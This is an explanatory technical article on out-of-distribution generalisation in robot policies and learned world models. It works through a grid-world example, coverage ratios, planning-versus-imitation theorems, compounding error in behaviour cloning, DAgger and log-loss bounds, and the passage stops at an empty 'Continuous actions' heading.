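# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned policies and learned world models

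## Policies, world models and what counts as out of distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working on inputs unlike those in its training data. It raises particular difficulties in systems that act, such as robots and game-playing programs, because their actions affect their later inputs. Many of these systems learn both a policy, which maps a situation to an action, and a world model, which predicts what an action will do. The two take different inputs, and engineers often train them on different data.

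Out-of-distribution generalisation is a loose term. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, define it for robots as reliable performance when observations, histories, tasks, dynamics or rewards follow a different distribution at test time than in training. This definition covers a new carpet, a new errand and a worn motor. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observed that the field had no agreed precise definition. A usable definition requires some vocabulary first.

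### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to get from one wall of a room to a door in the opposite wall, with a table in between. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: its position, heading and speed, and where the table stands. (A real robot has only camera images and other partial observations, but the definitions are easier to follow if we assume it knows the state.) At each step the robot takes an *action*, say a short move in some direction. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step, perhaps 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for learning to collect as much total reward as possible.

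A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Some policies also take a goal as input, so one network can steer a robot to either the door or the window. The large vision-language-action models of current robotics are also policies, because they turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

A *world model*, or *model* from here on, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. Mehta and colleagues distinguish these action-conditioned models from language-conditioned ones, which generate plausible futures that fit an instruction. Only action-conditioned models can evaluate a particular motor command, and they are the only kind meant here.

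To choose actions, a world model needs a *planner*, a procedure that searches over action sequences. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built one for a simulated agent that moves through rooms and mazes. An encoder network turns the current image and an image of the goal into vectors. For each action sequence the planner tries, the model predicts the vector that would follow each action, and the planner adds up the distances between these predictions and the goal's vector. The agent starts the sequence with the smallest total and, in most of the experiments, replans after every step. The researchers also made the agent avoid a place instead of approaching it by reversing the sign of this total, without retraining the model.

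A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state, usually giving less weight to later rewards. The estimate depends on the policy as well as the environment. In the same room, a spot beside the table, two metres from the door, has a high value under a policy that steers round the table and a low value under one that drives into its leg.

### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory τ is the record of one run: the first state, the first action, the second state and so on, up to some last step H. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, both write its probability as a product. Leaving out the reward, it is

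$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Suppose the robot starts in the left corner in half of all runs, and its policy chooses to go left round the table with probability 0.9 at each of the first two steps. The wheels sometimes slip, so each move succeeds with probability 0.95. The probability of starting in that corner and making two successful left moves is then 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.95)², or about 0.37.

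Training a policy fits the factor π, and training a world model fits the factor T. Neither fits d₀, which depends on where people place the robot. A planner learns no factor of its own and instead chooses actions by searching with the learned T, replacing π. A value function averages future reward over everything that can follow from a state, so a change in either π or T changes its correct value.

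Since the probability is a product, a comparison between training runs and test runs splits into factors too. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) treats the training data as the output of a data-collection policy π_c acting under dynamics q, and sets this against the deployed policy π acting in the true environment. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting ratio, for runs with the same distribution of starting states:

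$$\frac{q^{\pi_c}(\tau)}{p^{\pi}(\tau)}=\prod_t \frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\cdot\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The first fraction compares dynamics and the second compares policies. If the training dynamics match the real ones exactly, the first fraction equals 1 at every step, no matter how much the deployed policy differs from the one that gathered the data.

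Wibowo and colleagues warn that a fraction other than 1 in this formula does not show that the world has changed. A model can be wrong about a room where nothing has moved, and a deployed policy can differ from the data-collection policy because training improved it. They use "distributional shift" only for a change in whatever generates the interaction, such as the dynamics or the camera. If a robot enters a corner that its data never covered, they treat that as a gap in coverage.

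A change in the environment is different from a gap in training coverage. When a motor wears out, the same state and action lead to a different next state. The model's prediction is then out of date even though its input is familiar, and more data from the old motor would not fix this. In a coverage gap, the environment has not changed, but the learned function receives an input for which it had little or no training. Below, "out of distribution" and *novel* refer to inputs of this second kind, and *familiar* refers to inputs that the training data represent well.

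### Novelty as a ratio of frequencies

How often an input turns up depends on behaviour. The *visitation distribution* of a policy, d^π(s), is the share of time steps that the robot spends in state s when it follows π. It builds up step by step from the same factors as before:

$$d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a} d_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

Let d_t(s) be the probability of being in state s at time step t under policy π. Averaging d_t over the time steps gives d^π, the frequency of each state under π. Multiplying d^π(s) by π(a | s) gives the frequency of the pair (s, a). Because d^π depends on the policy, a new policy can change how often each state occurs even if the environment stays the same.

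The novelty of an input x can now be given a number:

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ at test time}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in training}}$$

For a policy, x is a state, together with a goal if the policy takes one, and for a world model, x is a state-action pair. If the robot spent 2% of its training steps in the strip of floor behind the table and spends 20% of its steps there at test time, the ratio for that strip is 10. The largest such ratio over all state-action pairs is called the coverage coefficient, and several guarantees for learned models depend on it. Positions on a floor are continuous, so no exact state ever recurs. The comparison therefore has to use probability densities or regions, and using regions requires choosing how finely to divide the floor.

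The ratio of test density to training density is large for inputs that are rare in training and infinite for inputs that are absent, because the denominator is zero. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) calls test inputs from regions of zero training density "out of support". More data from the same training distribution will slowly improve coverage of rare inputs, but it will never include the absent ones.

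In a finite dataset, the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is less clear. If one training step in a thousand falls in some region, a sample of 500 independent steps has about a 61% chance of missing that region. A learned function can therefore predict badly on rare inputs even when the training and test distributions are identical, as Sinha and colleagues point out.

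A high ratio also does not prove that anything will go wrong. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. No training photograph has a yellow pixel in that corner, but nobody seriously expects a practical classifier to fail on one that does. The ratio shows where the data give no direct evidence, but it does not determine what the learned function does there.

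### What the standard guarantee covers

The classic theory of supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption there is a real guarantee, which Aaronson and colleagues restate from work by Blumer and others in the 1980s. Let the true rule belong to a class of candidate rules, each of which answers 0 or 1. Draw at least

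$$m \ge \frac{C\cdot \mathrm{VCdim}}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

examples, where C is a constant and VCdim, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is (it is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of fresh draws from the same distribution.

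That is a bound on an average. With ε at 1%, the errors may be spread thinly over the whole room, or they may all fall in the 1% of cases where the robot is behind the table. In the second case, if the robot spends half its steps behind the table at test time, the ratio for that region is 50, and the error rate can rise from 1% to 50% without violating the guarantee.

Aaronson and colleagues calculate how many more examples are needed to restore the guarantee. They define ρ as the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability over all events with test probability at least ε. The theorem then holds for the test distribution if ερ replaces ε in the formula. If ρ is 1/50, this requires at least fifty times as many examples. If ρ is zero, the formula gives no finite number, and they concede that ρ is usually zero in the cases people care about.

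Nothing can be said in general about how a network will behave on inputs absent from its training data. Suppose a network learns to classify photographs of cats and dogs, all of which have a red corner pixel. The rule "answer cat for cats" fits every training photograph, but so does the rule "answer cat for cats if the corner pixel is red, and dog for cats if it is yellow". A network can represent the two almost equally easily, yet they disagree on every picture of a cat with a yellow corner pixel. Since both rules fit the data, which one the network learns depends on which the training method favours.

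Learned models of physical systems show the same weakness. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a dynamics model for a legged robot that was trained only on data from one fully trained policy. The model predicted that the robot would walk steadily under a different candidate policy, but in a high-fidelity simulator that policy made the robot collapse immediately. A model can make such errors even when it is highly accurate on its training distribution.

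Aaronson and colleagues offer a way past this impasse, but it requires assuming that the true rule depends on only a few of the input's features and considering only candidates that also use few. A candidate that fits the training data will then carry over to any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the candidate or the true rule uses, however much the other features differ. For the robot, a new carpet does no harm if the carpet's colour is irrelevant and the learned policy ignores it. Both conditions are needed, because a policy that relies on carpet colour can fail in a room with a new carpet even when colour makes no difference to the right action.

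The guarantee also fits robots imperfectly. Successive states in one crossing are not independent draws, since each depends on the last. The theorem covers yes-or-no answers, while a model predicts positions and speeds. Modern networks are also so flexible, relative to the number of examples, that Aaronson and colleagues do not think the standard theorems explain their success even on familiar inputs. We know mostly from observation that networks usually do well on new draws from their training distribution. This regularity is strong, but it concerns average error on that distribution.

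### Which distribution, and for which component

*On-policy data* come from running the policy that is being trained, so the training states are the ones that policy reaches. *Expert data* are recordings of a skilled person or program doing the task, and *behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. *Exploratory data* come from deliberately varied behaviour, such as random moves, so they include actions that an expert would not take.

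A policy and a world model in the same system can be trained on different data. Mehta and colleagues report that, in current practice, vision-language-action policies depend on robot recordings that pair observations and instructions with actions, while world models need trajectories that may not come from any particular task. *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) trains a robot's base policy on expert demonstrations, and trains a dynamics model on both demonstrations and runs of that policy, from early in its training to its final version. On two manipulation tasks, using these runs to train the dynamics model gave a higher success rate than using demonstrations with added noise or runs of a policy with occasional random actions.

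An input is out of distribution only relative to the training data of a particular component, such as a policy or a world model. The ratio w(x) is therefore undefined until both x and the training set in the denominator are specified. When the robot's wheel is jammed against the table leg, for example, the state is absent from the training data of a policy cloned from an expert that never hit the table. For a model trained on the robot's own early mistakes, the same state with the action "reverse" may be among the most common inputs. Levine and colleagues name the policy, the value function and the model as functions that can each be trained under one distribution and evaluated on another.

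## Why a situation can be new to one and familiar to the other

A policy and a world model have different inputs and targets, and often different training data. Any of these differences can make a situation new to one and familiar to the other. The differences are easy to count if we shrink the robot's room to a 10-by-10 grid and remove the table.

The robot occupies one cell, and its four actions move it one cell north, south, east or west, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A cell's coordinates are (column, row), counted from the south-west corner. The robot starts at (1, 1) and its goal is (10, 10). An expert always drives north along the west wall and then east along the north wall. The route has 19 cells and 18 moves, so behaviour cloning gets 18 labelled examples, each pairing a cell with the move the expert made there.

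### Different inputs

A policy for this single goal takes only the cell as input. The demonstrations cover 18 of the 100 possible inputs. If the robot starts at (5, 5), in the interior, the cloned policy receives an input that was not in the demonstrations.

A model takes a cell and an action, which makes 400 possible inputs. Suppose it learns from trials that each put the robot in a random cell and try a random move. Covering all 400 pairs takes about 2,600 trials on average. After that, (5, 5) is as familiar to the model as any other cell, and a planner can use the model to find a shortest path from there, even though nobody demonstrated one.

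The difference grows when the robot has to reach many goals. A policy that takes the goal as a second input has 9,900 possible inputs, one for each combination of a cell and a different goal cell, while the model still has 400. Practitioners often get more examples from their recordings by treating every later cell on a route as if it had been the goal, which turns the 18 examples into 171. Shorter recordings reduce this gain. If the same route is split into six recordings of three moves each, the method gives only 36 examples, none with a goal more than three moves away, but the model still has all 18 transitions. When Sobal and colleagues shortened their training trajectories, many goal-conditioned methods failed, which they explain by saying that far-away goals had become out of distribution for the policy.

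### Different targets

The best action in a cell depends on the goal and everything between it and the cell, whereas the next cell depends only on the current cell, the action and whatever is immediately next to the robot.

If the goal moves to (10, 1), the south-east corner, the nine "north" labels become wrong, because each now takes the robot further from the goal. The nine "east" labels are still right. All 18 recorded transitions also remain correct, because the goal does not affect where a move leads.

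A change in a distant part of the room can also make many of the labels wrong. Suppose the goal is back at (10, 10) and a partition separates the fifth and sixth columns, with one doorway in the north row, where the demonstrated route crosses. If that doorway is closed and another is opened in the south row, ten of the 18 labels become wrong, because the nine "north" moves lead away from the only doorway and the "east" move at (5, 10) runs into the partition. Of the 18 recorded transitions, only the one at (5, 10) becomes wrong. For the model that learned from random trials, four of the 400 predictions become wrong, those for moving east and west through the old and the new doorway.

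A model can sometimes predict pairs that its data never contained, because its target is local. Without the partition, the robot's next column depends on its present column and on whether the move goes east, west or neither. Its next row depends on its present row and on whether the move goes north, south or neither. That makes 30 combinations for the column and 30 for the row. If the robot tries all four moves in each of the 19 cells on the demonstrated route, it produces 76 of the 400 pairs, and these contain all 60 combinations. A model that works out column and row separately can then predict the other 324 pairs correctly. The 18 demonstrated moves alone contain only 20 of the 60 combinations, which are not enough to determine the outcome of any other pair.

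Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, a study of how world models cope with changed goals, give a general version of this argument. Split the next state into parts, and suppose that each part depends on only a few coordinates of the current state and action. If the test data never take those coordinates outside the combinations seen in training, the error in the whole next state is at most

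$$\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$$

where ε_k is the largest error in part k on its training inputs. The bound requires that training has found the right dependence for each part. It also requires the model to tell which regime applies, such as free motion, contact or grasping, because each regime has its own rules. Nam and colleagues present this as one sufficient condition and do not claim that training on expert data will meet it. Even our partition spoils the simple version, since whether a move east from the fifth column succeeds then depends on the row as well.

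### Different training data

Behaviour cloning needs recordings of somebody doing the task well, but a world model can learn from any transition, including those in failed attempts. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) fine-tuned a robot's world model on ten failed attempts to place a can in a basket, which would have been poor demonstrations for a policy to copy.

A model's data can be broader than a policy's, but often it isn't. Nam and colleagues point out that recorded datasets for world models often come from policies pursuing a goal. Some systems also use one network for both jobs and train it on the same recordings for each. In the grid, a model that learns only from the demonstrations has data on 18 of the 400 pairs, or 4.5%. This reverses the case of the interior start. At (1, 3), the cloned policy has an example, but a planner has to compare four moves and the model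 has data on only one of them.

Such a model can even ignore the action altogether without any sign of trouble in training. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that f(s, a) is the next state, and the expert always takes the action π_E(s) in state s. Nam and colleagues show that the predictor

$$\hat f(s,a)=f(s,\pi_E(s))$$

has zero error on the expert's data, although its output does not depend on a. In the grid, this predictor returns "one cell north" for every action along the west wall and "one cell east" for every action along the north wall. Whatever sequence of 18 moves the planner tries from (1, 1), the predicted result is the goal. The planner has no reason to prefer one sequence to another and may well start by going east, off the route, where the cloned policy would have driven straight to the goal.

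Nam and colleagues tested whether trained models drift towards this by holding the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much the model's internal representation changed. They used four simulated environments, including Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position and the expert usually approaches the block first. In all four, the representation changed less in regions where the expert's goal tightly constrained its behaviour. They add that a small change does not prove the prediction wrong.

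They also planned with these models on new tasks whose individual positions and actions all occur in the training data, though the combinations are rare there. Three of their predictors received true positions and angles instead of images, which rules out errors of vision. After training on inserting a peg into a slot, these three succeeded on 71–74% of insertion trials. On the new tasks, they succeeded on 81–92% of trials that required moving the arm around the slot without touching the peg, but on only 17–25% of trials that required pulling the peg out. Extraction may simply be a harder task, since no model trained on extraction serves as a comparison. But the one-step prediction error also rose, by factors of about 4 to 54, so the model is responsible for at least part of the failure. This fits the point about local targets, because an action has much the same effect everywhere in free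 space, whereas in contact its effect depends on exactly how the arm and the peg are placed.

### Five changes compared

The table applies these distinctions to the grid with the partition. The policy and the second model learn from the 18 demonstrated moves, while the first model learns from random trials covering all 400 pairs.

| Change | Cloned policy | Model from random trials | Model from demonstrations |
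|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Novel if the goal is an input; otherwise familiar, but the action still suits the old goal | Familiar | Novel wherever the planner considers leaving the old route |
| Start off the demonstrated route | Novel | Familiar | Novel |
| Untried action in a demonstrated cell | Familiar, because the action is not an input | Familiar | Novel |
| Changed dynamics: the doorway moves | Familiar input, but 10 of 18 labels are wrong | Familiar input, but 4 of 400 predictions are wrong | Familiar input, but 1 of 18 transitions is wrong |
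| Changed appearance: a new floor colour, seen by camera | Novel, unless the encoding drops colour | Novel, unless the encoding drops colour | Novel, unless the encoding drops colour |

After the doorway moves, four fresh transitions are enough to correct the model learned from random trials, and the planner will then find the new route by itself, whereas the policy needs new demonstrations. The model has this advantage only because the change is local. If a wiring fault swaps east and west, nine of the 18 labels, nine of the 18 recorded transitions and 200 of the 400 predictions are wrong.

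### How the encoding changes the answers

So far the robot has identified cells by their coordinates. Suppose instead that its sensors report only which of its four sides touch a wall, and that the room has no partition. All 64 interior cells then give the same reading, and the whole grid gives only nine. If the model only has to predict how far the robot will move, one trial of each action in the middle of the floor supplies data for all 64 cells, including those on the far side of the room.

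The same encoding can make a policy fail. If the goal is (5, 5), the right move is east from (3, 5) and west from (8, 5), but both cells give the same reading. Neither cell is new to a policy trained on many interior examples. More data will not help, because the input lacks the information needed to choose between east and west.

Other encodings help the policy, such as one that gives the number of columns and rows between the robot and the goal instead of their two positions. The 18 demonstrated examples then cover 18 displacements, which fit 495 of the 9,900 pairs of cell and goal. In an open room, the demonstrated action is right for all 495. With the partition back in place, some pairs with these familiar displacements need a different action, and the policy cannot distinguish them because the displacement does not include the doorway's position.

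With camera images, an encoder network learns which situations look alike, and the outcome is harder to predict. The agent and the block can each be in a familiar position but together make an unfamiliar image. Nam and colleagues trained models on Push-T and then tested them on a task called Avoid-T, in which the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. Planning with LeWorldModel, which learns its own image encoder, succeeded on 84.7% of Push-T trials but 27.3% of Avoid-T trials. DINO-WM, whose encoder was pretrained on images at large scale, fell from 74.0% to 11.3%. The three predictors that received true positions all scored at least 99% on Avoid-T, so the image encoding probably accounts for much of the loss. The Sensorimotor World Model, which resembles LeWorldModel but also learns to recover the action from two successive states, avoided this loss, scoring about 85% on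 both tasks.

How the action is encoded also matters. Most earlier models of this kind receive a robot's command as a short list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead compute where the command will put the robot's joints and draw that pose as a skeleton, seen from the camera's viewpoint. Their model only has to learn how objects respond, because the skeleton already shows how the command moves the arm, and it can reuse what it has learned about objects when the motion is new. On two standard measures of image similarity, it beat the strongest competing model by an average of 11.3% on familiar tasks. The margin was 16.8% on new tasks and, after brief fine-tuning, on new robot arms.

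### What a shared model is worth across many tasks

A planner can use a recorded transition for any goal, because where a move leads does not depend on the goal, whereas a demonstrated action is evidence only about the task the expert was doing. Planning should therefore improve relative to imitation as the number of tasks grows. Zhang and colleagues, whose robot planner outperformed imitation-trained policies on new layouts and tasks, give two theorems to this effect. Their work is a preprint, and they state that generative AI helped write the proofs and that they checked them line by line.

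In both theorems, the tasks share their states, actions, starting distribution and dynamics, and differ only in their rewards. There are S states, A actions, C tasks and H steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each learner gets K training episodes and must fix in advance how many to use for each task. The imitation learner gets expert actions but no rewards. The planner gets no expert data, but explores freely and estimates the dynamics. In the first theorem, it also has every task's reward function. The measure of failure is the shortfall, which is the best policy's expected total reward minus the learned policy's.

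The planner's half of the first theorem follows from a 2020 result by Jin and others on exploring without rewards. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its shortfall on every task at once is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5S^2A}{K}}$$

and the number of tasks does not appear. For imitation there is a lower bound. Whatever the imitation learner, some family of tasks exists on which its average shortfall is at least of the order of

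$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{H\,S\,C}{K}\right\}$$

The proof uses a simple family in which every action leaves the robot in its starting state. For each state and task, one randomly chosen action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. A demonstration reveals the right action for one state in one task and gives no information about other states or tasks. With only K/C demonstrations per task on average, some starting states are never demonstrated, so the learner can only guess the right action there.

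The planner does not win automatically. To bring the shortfall down to ε, it needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, while imitation needs at least about HSC/ε. The first number is smaller only when

$$C \gtrsim \frac{H^4SA}{\epsilon}$$

Zhang and colleagues accept that imitation is the better method when there are fewer tasks than this, and its error also falls faster with more data, as 1/K instead of 1/√K.

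For our grid, with H = 18, S = 100, A = 4 and a tolerated shortfall of 1, the threshold is about 42 million tasks, but the grid has only 100 cells to use as goals. The threshold is surely too high, because the planner's bound allows for noisy dynamics and the worst case, whereas 2,600 random trials usually reveal nearly everything in the grid. Still, Zhang and colleagues say that their robot experiments fall on the side of the threshold that favours the planner, since one workspace can have an open-ended list of jobs. If a grid of 100 cells requires 42 million tasks, the theorem gives that claim little support.

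The planner's advantage in the theorem comes from being able to compute the reward of any task, which the imitation learner cannot do. Knowing the shared dynamics perfectly would not help the imitation learner, because nothing moves in the family of tasks used for the proof. Zhang and colleagues show that if the planner had to estimate each task's reward separately from samples, the same lower bound would apply to it. Planning therefore has this advantage only when there is a way to score the outcome of a task that was not in training. In the grid, that means checking whether the robot is in the goal cell. For a job described in words, their system uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to judge whether the imagined result is a success.

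The second theorem withholds the reward functions from both learners. It assumes known features φ(s, a) of each state-action pair and known features ψ(c) of each task c. The probability of each next state is linear in φ, and the expected reward at step h is

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\,\Theta_h\,\psi(c)$$

where Θ_h is an unknown matrix that the planner estimates from noisy rewards. The planner also needs an environment in which some way of exploring reaches every direction of the feature space. A constant κ > 0 measures how well the best such exploration covers the worst direction. The planner's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√K) on every task, including tasks it never trained on.

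The imitation learner's policy calculates a score for each action from φ and ψ and takes the action with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which no such policy is optimal if the score is a polynomial of degree below A in the task features, regardless of how many demonstrations the learner is trained on.

The construction amounts to a choice between two rooms. With A = 4, the first room has exits facing north, east, south and west, and the second has exits facing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. The robot picks a room and then an exit. Each task specifies a compass direction, and the reward is (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between that direction and the robot's exit, so closer exits earn more. As the specified direction turns through a full circle, the better room changes every 45 degrees, eight times in all. A polynomial of degree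 3 in the sine and cosine of the direction can change sign at most six times, so it must give the wrong room for some directions. The planner stores which way each exit faces and compares the rooms when it is given the task, whereas a policy has to contain the result of that comparison for every direction in advance.

The theorem concerns exact optimality, and in the example the mistakes reduce the reward only slightly. A policy that always picks the first room and then its best exit never loses more than 0.15 of a possible reward of 1. With 20 exits in each room, it always loses less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a polynomial of high degree may need few parameters. Neural networks are not limited to low-degree polynomials either, so the theorem does not show that the large policies used in current robotics cannot express the right behaviour.

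### When the planner relies on a learned value function

So far the planner has searched all the way to the goal. There are about 69 billion sequences of 18 moves, though a grid this small allows shortcuts in the search. In larger problems, planners usually look a limited number of steps ahead, and many use a learned value function to score the states where the search stops.

Like a policy, a value function needs the goal as an input if it serves more than one, and the value it learns to predict depends on the whole future. Suppose it learned from the demonstrations alone, and the planner at (5, 5) looks three moves ahead with the model learned from random trials. The model correctly predicts the 16 different cells where the plans end, but none lies on the demonstrated route, so the value function has no data on them. The start is therefore new to the value function, as it was to the cloned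 policy. A new goal causes a problem even on the route. The corner (1, 10) is halfway to the original goal, but no cell is further from a new goal at (10, 1). The planner could use the model to recompute all the values for each new goal, which is easy with 100 cells but takes a lot of computation in a robot's state space.

Scoring states by their distance from the goal avoids a learned value function, but it can still mislead the planner. In one of Nam and colleagues' tests, an agent that had learned to cross between two rooms had to follow a triangular route instead. Only the agent's position varied, and every position was familiar, so the images were too. One-step prediction error hardly rose for any of the five image-based models, and for most it fell. Yet planning success dropped for three of them, in one case from 90% to 73%. The planner measured distance in pixels or in a model's learned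 vectors, and neither has to match the number of moves remaining. Planners that used the agent's true position still succeeded every time.

Zhang and colleagues replace the value function with a vision-language model, which is also learned. They bound the loss from a single decision by the sum of several errors: the coarseness of the search, any part of the first proposal's error too large for the search to correct, the world model's errors, and the vision-language model's errors in correcting a plan and in ranking the candidates. Simulating more candidates reduces only the error from the coarseness of the search. Even with a perfect world model, the vision-language model's errors would remain, and they may grow when a scene is unlike the images in its own training data.

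## What happens when a policy leaves the states it was trained on

A cloned policy is trained only on states its expert visited, but its own mistakes can take it to others. Suppose the robot in the 10-by-10 grid has learned from the expert's route along the west and north walls. At (1, 5) it moves east instead of north and arrives at (2, 5). None of the 18 examples covers that cell, so the data do not determine what the policy does next. It may go north and still reach the goal, or it may move back and forth between two cells for the rest of the run.

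Testing the policy on fresh demonstrations would not reveal this problem, because the expert never enters (2, 5) in those either.

### How a small error rate becomes a large loss

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell on how much a policy that imitates an expert can lose. The bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that each step has a loss between 0 and 1. The horizon H is the number of steps in a run. The policy's error rate ε is the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states on the expert's runs.

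Write ε_t for the error rate at step t, so that the ε_t add up to Hε. Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. From then on the policy may be in states for which it has no data. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes H − t + 1 steps. Its expected extra cost is therefore at most

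$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t \;=\; H^2\epsilon$$

For an error rate ε of 0.001 and a horizon H of 100, the bound on the extra cost is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be Hε, or 0.1.

The figure of 10 is attainable. If all the errors fall on the first step, the policy errs there with probability 0.1 and can then lose all 100 steps. For errors spread evenly across the steps, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability of a first error at step t as ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers from that error, the expected loss in our example is about 4.9 steps, still nearly fifty times the linear figure.

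Mistakes in real tasks are often easier to correct. In the open grid, a single wrong move adds at most two moves to the robot's run if the expert then takes over. Let u be the largest such penalty in any state the policy reaches. Ross and colleagues show that a policy with error rate ε *on its own runs* has a total penalty of at most uHε relative to the expert. The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time, and each replacement adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step. With u = 2, the bound for our example is 0.2. Beside a staircase, however, one wrong move can ruin the whole run, so u can be as large as H and the bound is quadratic again.

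### DAgger

The uHε bound is useful only if the policy has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to achieve this. DAgger first trains a policy on the expert's runs. It then runs that policy, has the expert label every state reached with the right action, adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats. If the robot strays to (2, 5), the expert labels that cell "north" and the next policy is trained on that example. In an optional variant, the expert chooses some of the actions during early runs, so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

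Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track floating in space, where a linear controller steered the kart from the game image. More laps by the human expert did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. After 15 iterations of DAgger, each using one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no example of getting unstuck.

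DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy in each round and then incurs a loss. A *no-regret* learner's average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the current policy's disagreement with the expert on the states that policy reached. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over all N rounds. With a no-regret learner, at least one policy in the sequence must have a loss close to ε_N on its own runs. With unlimited runs per round, about H rounds (ignoring logarithms) bring that policy's loss to within the order of 1/H of ε_N. With a few runs per round, the basic analysis requires about H² rounds.

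ε_N stays high if no policy in the class can match the expert on all the collected states, and more rounds will not fix that. In the Mario experiment, the best version of DAgger travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. Its proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which holds for the linear controllers but generally not for deep networks.

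The method is also expensive, since the expert has to label states throughout training and a real robot has to make its mistakes in order to learn from them. Even then, the guarantee covers only the environment in which the policy ran, so it would lapse if the grid's doorway moved. (*Data as Demonstrator*, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes, applies the same idea to models that predict several steps ahead.)

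### When the horizon stops mattering

For years, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for querying the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that ordinary cloning can do much better than this bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. This loss sums log(1/π(a | s)) over the recorded actions.

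Their argument considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run. It makes no difference which of them is driving, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the policy loses at most Rp. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to finding the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable, and this controls p directly. With n demonstrations and a finite class Π of candidate policies that includes the expert, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

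$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This bound does not depend on the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and a total reward of at most 1, it is 0.14 whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. The H²ε bound still holds, but it is no longer the best guarantee available.

If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this for all problems, even if it can query the expert and knows the dynamics. The bound also depends on the number of candidate policies, |Π|. Using a single network at every step keeps log |Π| fixed, but with a separate policy for each step it grows with H, and the bound becomes quadratic again. DAgger can still help in that case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had found that no algorithm could beat H² without further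 assumptions, even with queries to the expert. The newer linear bound is consistent with this because it adds such assumptions.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. In both, longer runs did not increase the shortfall once rewards were rescaled to remove the effect of run length. But their theory does not account for the racing game result. A linear function of the pixels probably could not reproduce human steering, which would mean the expert was not among the candidate policies. Foster and colleagues say that querying the expert may still have a practical advantage when there is such a mismatch.

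### Continuous actions

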